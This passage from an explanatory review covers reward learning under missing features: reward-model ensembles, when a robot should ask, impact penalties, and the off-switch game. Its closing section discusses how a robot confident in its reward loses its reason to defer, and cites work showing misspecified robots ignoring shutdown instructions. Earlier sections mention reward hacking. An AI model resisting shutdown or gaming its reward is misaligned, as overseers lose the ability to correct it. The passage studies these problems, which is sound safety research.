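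Some newer methods estimate epistemic uncertainty without training a full ensemble. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) trains one reward model and then calculates a bell curve of plausible values for the roughly 512 parameters in its final layer. An answer gets a wide range of scores if its internal features differ from those in the training comparisons. But the language model underneath stays frozen. If it represents varnished and ordinary floors with the same numbers, both floors get the same score and the same uncertainty.

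Tests of these methods can also miss the effects of unobserved features. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) ranks test examples by each method's uncertainty and measures errors on the least uncertain half. RewardUQ aims for ranges that match the true probabilities of people's preferences. Both are sensible checks on whether a model's uncertainty reflects the limits of its data. But if raters couldn't see a security flaw, a model can predict their choices with perfectly calibrated confidence and still be wrong about the code.

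Even ordinary errors can be hard to predict from disagreement. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect gave no significant improvement. They suspected that the reward models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results a year later fit that explanation.

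### Which differences help, and what they cost

More varied ensembles usually cost more, although developers can save money by reusing language models that others have already trained.

| What differs between members | Cost of training | Cost of scoring an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final scoring layer only | About one model | About one model |
| Fine-tuning seed and settings | One fine-tuning per member | One model per member |
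| The same, with parameters averaged | One fine-tuning per member | One model |
| Pretraining seed | One pretraining per member | One model per member |
| Existing models from different developers | One fine-tuning per member | One model per member |

Giving one reward model several final layers takes the least compute, and it can work surprisingly well against errors that differ between ensemble members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three complete reward models with one model that had three final layers, using 1.3-billion-parameter models and a 6.7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. Policies trained on either reached a similar true reward. But the three layers receive the same internal features, so they can disagree only about how to weigh them. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with separate low-rank additions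 inside the network resisted reward hacking better than members with separate final layers.

Adding members of the same kind to an ensemble soon stops helping. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain from adding a fourth member but little from adding a fifth. Using members with different pretraining helps more, as it did with the Reddit summaries. But Kohli's nine judges shared most of their errors even though they came from seven developers, perhaps because the developers use similar text and training methods.

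Adding a judge with access to different information would help more with a missing feature. This could be a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or a reviewer who has read the sources. If the judge is accurate, it could give Z a score of −2 when the five reward models all give it 4. The mean of the six scores would still be 3, so developers would need to treat the judge's score as evidence about the others' errors instead of averaging it with theirs.

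An outside judge makes errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single outside measure looks exactly like an error that the whole ensemble shares. Two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. Unrelated errors are plausible when one measure is a program that checks answers and the other is a separate language model, but less so when both are language models. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside models from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, where no program could check the answers, the estimated loss in quality depended on which model they trusted.

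## When should a system ask, and when should it leave things unchanged?

The person whose preferences are missing usually has the best information about a missing weight, and a system can ask them. But questions take up people's time, so the system needs a way to decide which answers are worth having. It also needs a way to act until it has those answers, and one option is to leave unchanged whatever it doesn't understand.

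### What an answer is worth

In the delivery example, Route A scores −10 + 5w and Route B scores −14. Suppose there is a 10% chance that w is −10, because the strange tiles are freshly varnished, and otherwise w is 0. Route A then averages −15, so a robot that can't ask takes Route B and scores −14. If someone tells it which case is true, it takes Route A nine times in ten and Route B the rest of the time. Its average score is

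0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−14) = −10.4.

The answer is worth 3.6 points. The robot loses one point per minute, so it should ask if it expects a reply in less than 3.6 minutes and the interruption doesn't inconvenience the person.

The table shows the same calculation for other chances of harm. The last column gives the robot's uncertainty about the tiles in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

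| Chance that the tiles are harmful | Choice without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 8% | Either | 3.68 | 0.40 |
| 10% | B | 3.60 | 0.47 |
| 50% | B | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | B | 0.40 | 0.47 |

An answer is most useful for choosing between the two routes when they are tied. The robot's uncertainty is highest at a different point, when the probability is 50%. Many systems ask the question that should reduce their uncertainty most, which is sensible if they don't yet know what choices they will face. A robot that already knows its two routes would do better to calculate how much an answer would improve its choice.

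People also make mistakes. If the person is right 90% of the time, the answer is worth 2.8 points instead of 3.6, and if they are right 60% of the time, only 0.3. But an answer about a weight can be reused, so if the robot will cross the same floor a hundred times, a perfect answer is worth 360 points.

If a robot is certain that a feature's weight is zero, this calculation gives asking a value of zero, so the robot never asks. It will ask only if it already gives some probability to the feature mattering.

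### Noticing that no known feature fits

As mentioned earlier, one sign of a gap is behaviour that none of the robot's features can explain. The method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* looks for this by estimating β, which measures how consistently the person's behaviour follows a reward, together with the weights. For every set of weights it considers, the robot finds the most likely β. If that β is below a threshold for all of them, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. (The method fixes the overall length of the weight vector, because doubling every weight and halving β would predict the same behaviour.)

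The paper's examples use the coffee-carrying arm described earlier. When a perfect simulated demonstration keeps the cup close to the table, the robot assigns a high probability to the right weights and a high β. When a person demonstrates the same thing less smoothly, the robot still finds the right weights but with a lower β. When a perfect demonstration keeps the cup away from a person's body, and the robot has no feature for that distance, the probability spreads over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

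Someone can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. The robot then works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows, and sets

confidence ∝ 1 / (actual push² − smallest push²).

Suppose a person pushes the arm with a force of 5 units. If 4.9 units would have brought it equally close to the table, the person was probably just trying to bring it that close. If 3 units would have been enough, confidence in that explanation is about 16 times lower, and the rest of the force was probably meant for something else, such as keeping the cup upright.

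In the paper, a person pushed a robot to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature was distance to the table. Without this check, the robot treated the pushes as instructions about that distance, learned weights that didn't match the person's preferences, and moved in an oscillating path. With the check, it mostly left its weight on distance unchanged. This kept it from learning something false, but it still didn't learn that the mug should be upright.

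### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the robot asks for the missing feature when its confidence drops too low. The person teaches the feature with "feature traces". To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they hold the robot's arm directly above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance, repeating this in several directions.

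The robot assumes that the feature falls steadily along each trace, so a trace with 11 recorded positions gives 55 ordered pairs. The robot trains a small neural network on these pairs, using the same formula that reward models use for preferences. It also trains the network to give similar values to all the starting positions, and to do the same for all the end positions.

The new feature starts with a weight of zero in the reward. The robot then immediately returns to the push it couldn't explain and uses it as evidence, moving the weight in the direction of that push.

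The method assumes that the person knows what they were trying to correct, which is reasonable when they have just pushed the robot. Some features are also harder to teach by moving an arm, and Bobu and colleagues give the example of slowing down near objects. In a user study with a simulated arm, non-experts taught features good enough to help the robot, but the benefit for the final reward was less clear than with features taught by experts.

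A reward model's poor fit to human feedback reveals a missing feature only if someone has reacted to that feature. For example, if a delivery robot has never approached varnish, nobody will have pushed it away, so the feedback won't show that varnish matters.

### Noticing a feature that nobody controlled

A second way to detect a gap applies to features already on the robot's list. The test in the May 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, described earlier, relies on a feature's values tending to scatter when the demonstrator isn't controlling them. But a spread of ten centimetres may be large for a cup's height and small for its distance from a person. So Merker and colleagues first simulate a demonstrator for each possible combination of features they might attend to, and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator attends to it and when they don't.

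The robot then compares the real demonstrations with these records. Suppose the observed spread in distance to the laptop is eight times as common among demonstrators who ignore the laptop as among those who watch it. A robot that began with even odds would put the chance that the person ignored the laptop at 89%. The calculation assumes that the spread of each feature is independent of the others, and that people attend to a feature either throughout a session or not at all. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is quite true.

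When the robot finds a neglected feature, it says, for instance, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It treats the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature and the old ones mainly about everything else.

In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features and could request up to five more. Whichever feature was missing, it recovered the true reward faster than robots that asked about random features. But asking about a neglected feature isn't always worthwhile. When the missing feature was height above the table, the robot had little to gain from asking, because paths that were good on the other three features happened to be fairly good on height too.

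### Telling people what the robot doesn't know

Merker and colleagues then had twelve people guide a real robot arm by hand. Before asking for three demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, acted out the path it currently preferred, or named the feature it was unsure about. The table gives the average change in the true reward of the paths the robot chose afterwards, where 1 is the full range of scores among the test paths.

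| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in true reward |
|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| acted out its preferred path | −0.016 |
| named the feature | +0.021 |

More teaching made the robot slightly worse unless the feature was named. However, the robot also interpreted the demonstrations differently in that condition, because it could assume only there that people had concentrated on the named feature. When the researchers removed this adjustment, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that it helps to know what people were attending to than that naming a feature improves their demonstrations.

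Naming the feature did change people's demonstrations. People who were given the name nearly always said they had emphasised that feature, whereas those who watched the robot act out a path often misidentified the problem. But people given the name also controlled the other features less carefully, so a request that fixes one gap in what the robot has learned can create others if the robot does not account for the request when learning from the new demonstrations.

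People didn't find the task easier when the robot named the feature. Five preferred this version, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred seeing the path said it was easier to make a small change to an existing movement.

All the participants knew from the instructions that all four features mattered, so the study left out an important case, in which the robot has to find out that someone is indifferent to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

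### Showing two paths and asking which is better

In their October 2026 follow-up, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons, in which the robot shows two paths and the person picks one. The robot starts from the three-part prior described earlier, which is completely flat for neglected features, so the comparisons expected to be most informative are those where the two paths differ in these features.

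The prior's advantage over the standard method shrank from 13.0% after five questions to 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a sharp utensil past a person, and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and where the utensil pointed. The standard method uses its early questions to undo false conclusions from the demonstrations, so the prior helps most when people will answer only a few questions.

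In another experiment, a real robot arm carried a knife in a kitchen where it was supposed to stay away from a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the robot with the three-part prior kept the knife away from it. The standard method's best paths still brought the knife much closer to the cat, even after ten questions. The two methods did equally well when the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, because the available paths varied so much in blade direction that almost any question revealed something about it.

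Twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The robot used either the standard prior or the new one, and it either named the neglected feature or did not. The new prior and naming the feature each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both improved it most. Naming the feature also reduced the average workload people reported from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, although they didn't rank the versions that named it significantly higher.

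People rated comparisons as much less physically demanding than guiding the arm: 3.8, versus 31.7 from a different group of twelve who gave demonstrations in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload wasn't significant.

The robot in this study was told in advance which feature the demonstrations had neglected. A robot that has to work this out may ask about the wrong feature, which wastes the person's time and can also wrongly reset a well-taught weight to zero, as happened in some of the simulations.

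Asking about dangerous behaviour is also difficult in practice, because the robot has to show people a path before they can reject it. Merker and colleagues used simulated clips because running arbitrary paths on a real arm is unsafe. They did not filter out the dangerous paths, citing evidence that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour overrate the behaviour people reject.

### The limits of directing attention

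Naming the neglected feature helped most in the first few questions. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot that named it reached its best performance early and then got worse as it asked more questions.

This happened because the simulated people, when told to focus on the laptop, ignored everything else and always chose the path further from the laptop. Their choices confirmed that distance from the laptop was good but didn't show how much they would give up for it. The robot grew more confident that the laptop's weight was large, and since the method limits the total length of the weight vector to 1, the other weights had to shrink. If the laptop's weight rises to 0.9, the remaining weights can have a combined length of at most 0.44. If the true figures were 0.6 for the laptop and 0.8 for the rest, the robot would then give up far too much elsewhere to stay away from the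 laptop.

Real people noticed the same problem. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider the other features again once the robot has learned the basics about the neglected one, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions halfway would confuse people.

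Questions to a designer have a different limitation. Active inverse reward design asks the designer which of several candidate rewards would produce the best behaviour on a training map. If the map has no lava, the answers reveal nothing about lava's weight, and neither would a written reward. To address this, the robot can ask about one batch of maps at a time and carry its updated beliefs into the next. When lava first appears in a later batch, the robot can plan cautiously around it and ask about it then. But the number of questions can understate the designer's work, since one question needs ten answers if the designer has to judge the candidates on each of ten maps.

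### Asking before changing anything unknown

In 2018, Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a rule that doesn't use probabilities. The robot sorts features into three kinds. It may change free features, must not change locked ones, and treats unknown ones as locked until a person says otherwise. For example, a robot might know that it may open doors and must not move the filing cabinet, but not know whether it may dirty the carpet.

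A system doesn't need to ask about most unknown features, because no plan worth considering would change them. It first finds the plans that would be best under some possible set of answers, then asks only about the features those plans change. If it can't ask about all of these, it chooses the questions that minimise its largest possible regret.

Suppose a robot has a safe route that takes 20 minutes. Crossing the carpet would reduce this to 12 minutes, and moving a box would reduce it to 15. The robot may ask one question.

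- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box is free. The robot takes 20 minutes when it could have taken 15, a regret of 5.
- If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet is free. The robot takes 20 minutes when it could have taken 12, a regret of 8.

The system asks whether the carpet is "free" to change or "locked", not how much weight to give it. This makes the question easy to answer but loses information. Someone might accept a dirty carpet to save an hour but not to save a minute, and neither answer can express that.

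The rule also works only if the robot has a safe plan before it asks any questions, and a robot already standing on the carpet may not have one. The same researchers studied this case in 2020, with a robot that asks questions until it either finds a safe plan or establishes that none exists.

### Holding the unmentioned features still

Treating every unknown feature as locked is close to the first remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse. They assume that the robot must keep every feature outside its proxy at its starting value. The proxy scores the features it includes as the true reward would if the others stayed at those values.

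The proxy reward then equals the true reward in every state the robot can reach (Proposition 2), because the only features that could make the two differ never change. Any increase in the proxy reward is therefore also an increase in the true reward.

The earlier recommender example shows how large that gain might be. Its four features are revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, and the squares of their values can sum to at most 100.

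| Starting point | True reward at the start | After optimising without restriction | After holding diversity and well-being still |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 14.1 | 16 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 14.1 | 16 |

From the first starting point, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so the robot can do neither harm nor good. From the second, it can raise revenue and engagement to 7 each. This leaves users much better off than before, but diversity and well-being are still close to zero, and the best possible score is 20.

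The guarantee covers only the features outside the proxy. If the designer gives revenue ten times too much weight, the robot at (1, 1, 7, 7) trades engagement for revenue, and the true reward falls from 16 to about 15.5. More seriously, the robot has to keep a large set of features unchanged when nobody has listed them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

### Changing the proxy along the way

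In the second remedy, a person can replace the proxy or switch off an "efficient" robot at regular intervals. A robot is efficient if it never chooses a state when another possible state has at least as high a proxy reward, changes no feature by more, and changes some feature by less.

Theorem 3 is the earlier result that such a robot's small gains are real if its proxy contains the most sensitive features. Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure in which the person repeatedly checks which features are currently the most sensitive, puts those in the proxy and lets the robot run briefly. The robot must move slowly enough to stay in the region where Theorem 3 holds until the next check.

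The guarantee ends when the most sensitive feature outside the proxy becomes as sensitive as those inside. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and takes all its resources from diversity, which an efficient robot may do. The guarantee ends when revenue, engagement and diversity are each about 4.1 and well-being is still 7. The true reward at that point is 19.4, just short of the best possible 20.

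The method in Proposition 5 combines the two remedies and reaches the best state. In each round, the proxy contains the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, and the robot leaves all other features unchanged. For the recommender, the first round could pair revenue with diversity. Their squares sum to 50, so the robot moves both to 5, and the true reward rises from 16 to 18. The second round does the same for engagement and well-being, which raises the true reward to 20.

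It took two rounds because the person knew exactly how much every feature mattered at each step. A rough judgement might be enough for a feature like well-being, which is hard to measure but familiar to everyone. But the person can't judge how much a feature matters if nobody has thought of it.

The efficiency assumption is also stronger than it looks. If a robot's reward gives a vase zero weight and two routes take equally long, the robot has no reason to avoid the one that breaks the vase. The assumption requires the robot to always take the harmless route, so someone has to build that preference in.

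### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have tried to make systems leave things unchanged by using impact measures, which subtract a penalty from the system's reward when it changes the world too much. The simplest measure penalises any change to the features on a list, so it protects only those features. Two later measures penalise changes in what the system could still do.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. For every state of the world, the robot compares how easily it could get there now with how easily it could have got there from a baseline state:

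penalty = average over states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability now).

Suppose a robot can stand in any of ten places and a vase is either intact or broken, which makes 20 states. From the baseline, where the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only the ten with a broken vase. It has lost half the states, so the penalty is 0.5 (ignoring how long each state takes to reach). Walking to another place has no penalty because the robot can walk back. This is the "penalty for lost options" that did well with the toy train in Shah and colleagues' tests.

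Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces states with a set of auxiliary rewards. These are goals the robot isn't pursuing, and designers can even generate them at random. The penalty is

sum over auxiliary rewards of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|.

If the robot could earn 8 on an auxiliary reward after doing nothing but only 5 after breaking the vase, that reward adds 3 to the penalty. It also adds 3 if an action raises what the robot could earn to 11, so the penalty discourages both gaining power and losing options. In a later paper from the same year, Turner and colleagues reduced side effects in a more complicated grid world with a single randomly generated auxiliary reward.

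Both measures can protect a feature that nobody has named or weighted, as long as changing it affects what the robot can do later. But the robot has to be able to tell the changed state from the original. If varnish with wheel marks looks the same to it as clean varnish, the marks make no state harder to reach and change no auxiliary reward. The penalty therefore leaves out any feature that the robot doesn't represent. Relative reachability also ignores harm that the robot could reverse, even if it never does.

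### Unchanged compared with what?

An impact measure needs a baseline, and each of the usual choices has its own failure.

| Baseline | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The robot resists changes that other people make |
| The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own good work |
| The world as it would be if the robot did nothing from now on | The robot has no reason to repair earlier damage |

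Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot beside a sushi conveyor belt. Eating sushi can't be undone, so a robot that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop a customer who is about to eat some.

For the second, they put a vase on the belt, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off before it falls. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

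The third baseline avoids this because it is reset at each step to what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe. But if the robot has left a door open and rain is coming in, doing nothing leaves the door open, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close it. The robot also has to predict delayed effects, because at the moment it lights a fuse, the world looks almost the same as if it had done nothing.

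### When the present state is bad or getting worse

One objection to leaving things unchanged is that the present state may not be worth protecting. The neglected feed at (1, 1, 1, 1) has hardly any diversity or well-being, and a robot that holds those features fixed keeps them low. The present state may also get worse without intervention. If a pipe is leaking, for example, the floor may flood while the robot waits for permission to touch the valve.

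A defender can reply that leaving something alone keeps the choice open until someone can answer, and doesn't imply that it is good as it is. If the owner of a cold room turns out to want it warm, the robot can heat it an hour later, but it can't remove the marks it made in fresh varnish. The first mistake is easier to correct, even if the robot has no idea which is more likely.

This reply works for the cold room but not for the leak, where waiting destroys the options. The calculation from the delivery example applies there too. An answer about the tiles was worth 3.6 points, and the robot lost one point a minute while waiting. If it lost two points a minute instead, it should ask only if it expected an answer within 1.8 minutes. In an emergency the answer may come too late to help, and the robot should then act on its best estimate, preferably by doing something it can undo, such as closing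 the valve.

When a state is bad but stable, the system has reason to ask soon, because each day of waiting prolongs the harm. Leaving things unchanged by default does the most harm when nobody ever asks.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

So far the robot has asked because it expected the answer to improve its choice. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, uses the same reasoning to explain why a robot might let a person switch it off. Suppose an action has an unknown value U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. A robot that waits for the person's decision gets

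E[max(U, 0)],

provided that the person knows what they want and chooses accordingly. This is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off. If U is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average, and waiting is worth 5.

The robot gains nothing by waiting once it is sure of U. An uncertain robot defers to people because they can give it information about the reward. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to ask, or to stop when they object. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference.

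The robot needn't be completely certain for this to happen. Suppose the delivery robot believes there is only a 0.5% chance that the tiles are harmful, and it thinks people are right about such things 90% of the time. If someone tells it that the floor is freshly varnished, its estimate rises to 4.3%, still below the 8% at which it would switch to Route B. It would cross the floor whatever the person said, so by its own calculation the question is worth nothing.

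A robot that has learned all it can from people may still need to defer to them if a feature that matters is missing from its candidate rewards, because then none of the candidates is the true reward. For example, it may gather many answers about ordinary floors of the same colour and become confident about a reward that can't express varnish at all. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors of this kind in a robot's candidates or starting beliefs can lead it to ignore an instruction to shut down.

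A check for poor fit might help, because repeated objections that the robot can't explain suggest that its list of features is incomplete. The designer would have to make the robot stop when the check fails, even if stopping is a mistake according to its current reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedies have the same requirement, since they work only if the robot doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's rule partly meets this requirement, because it makes the robot ask before changing an unknown feature, however small the robot estimates the risk to be. But the rule doesn't cover features missing from the robot's list.
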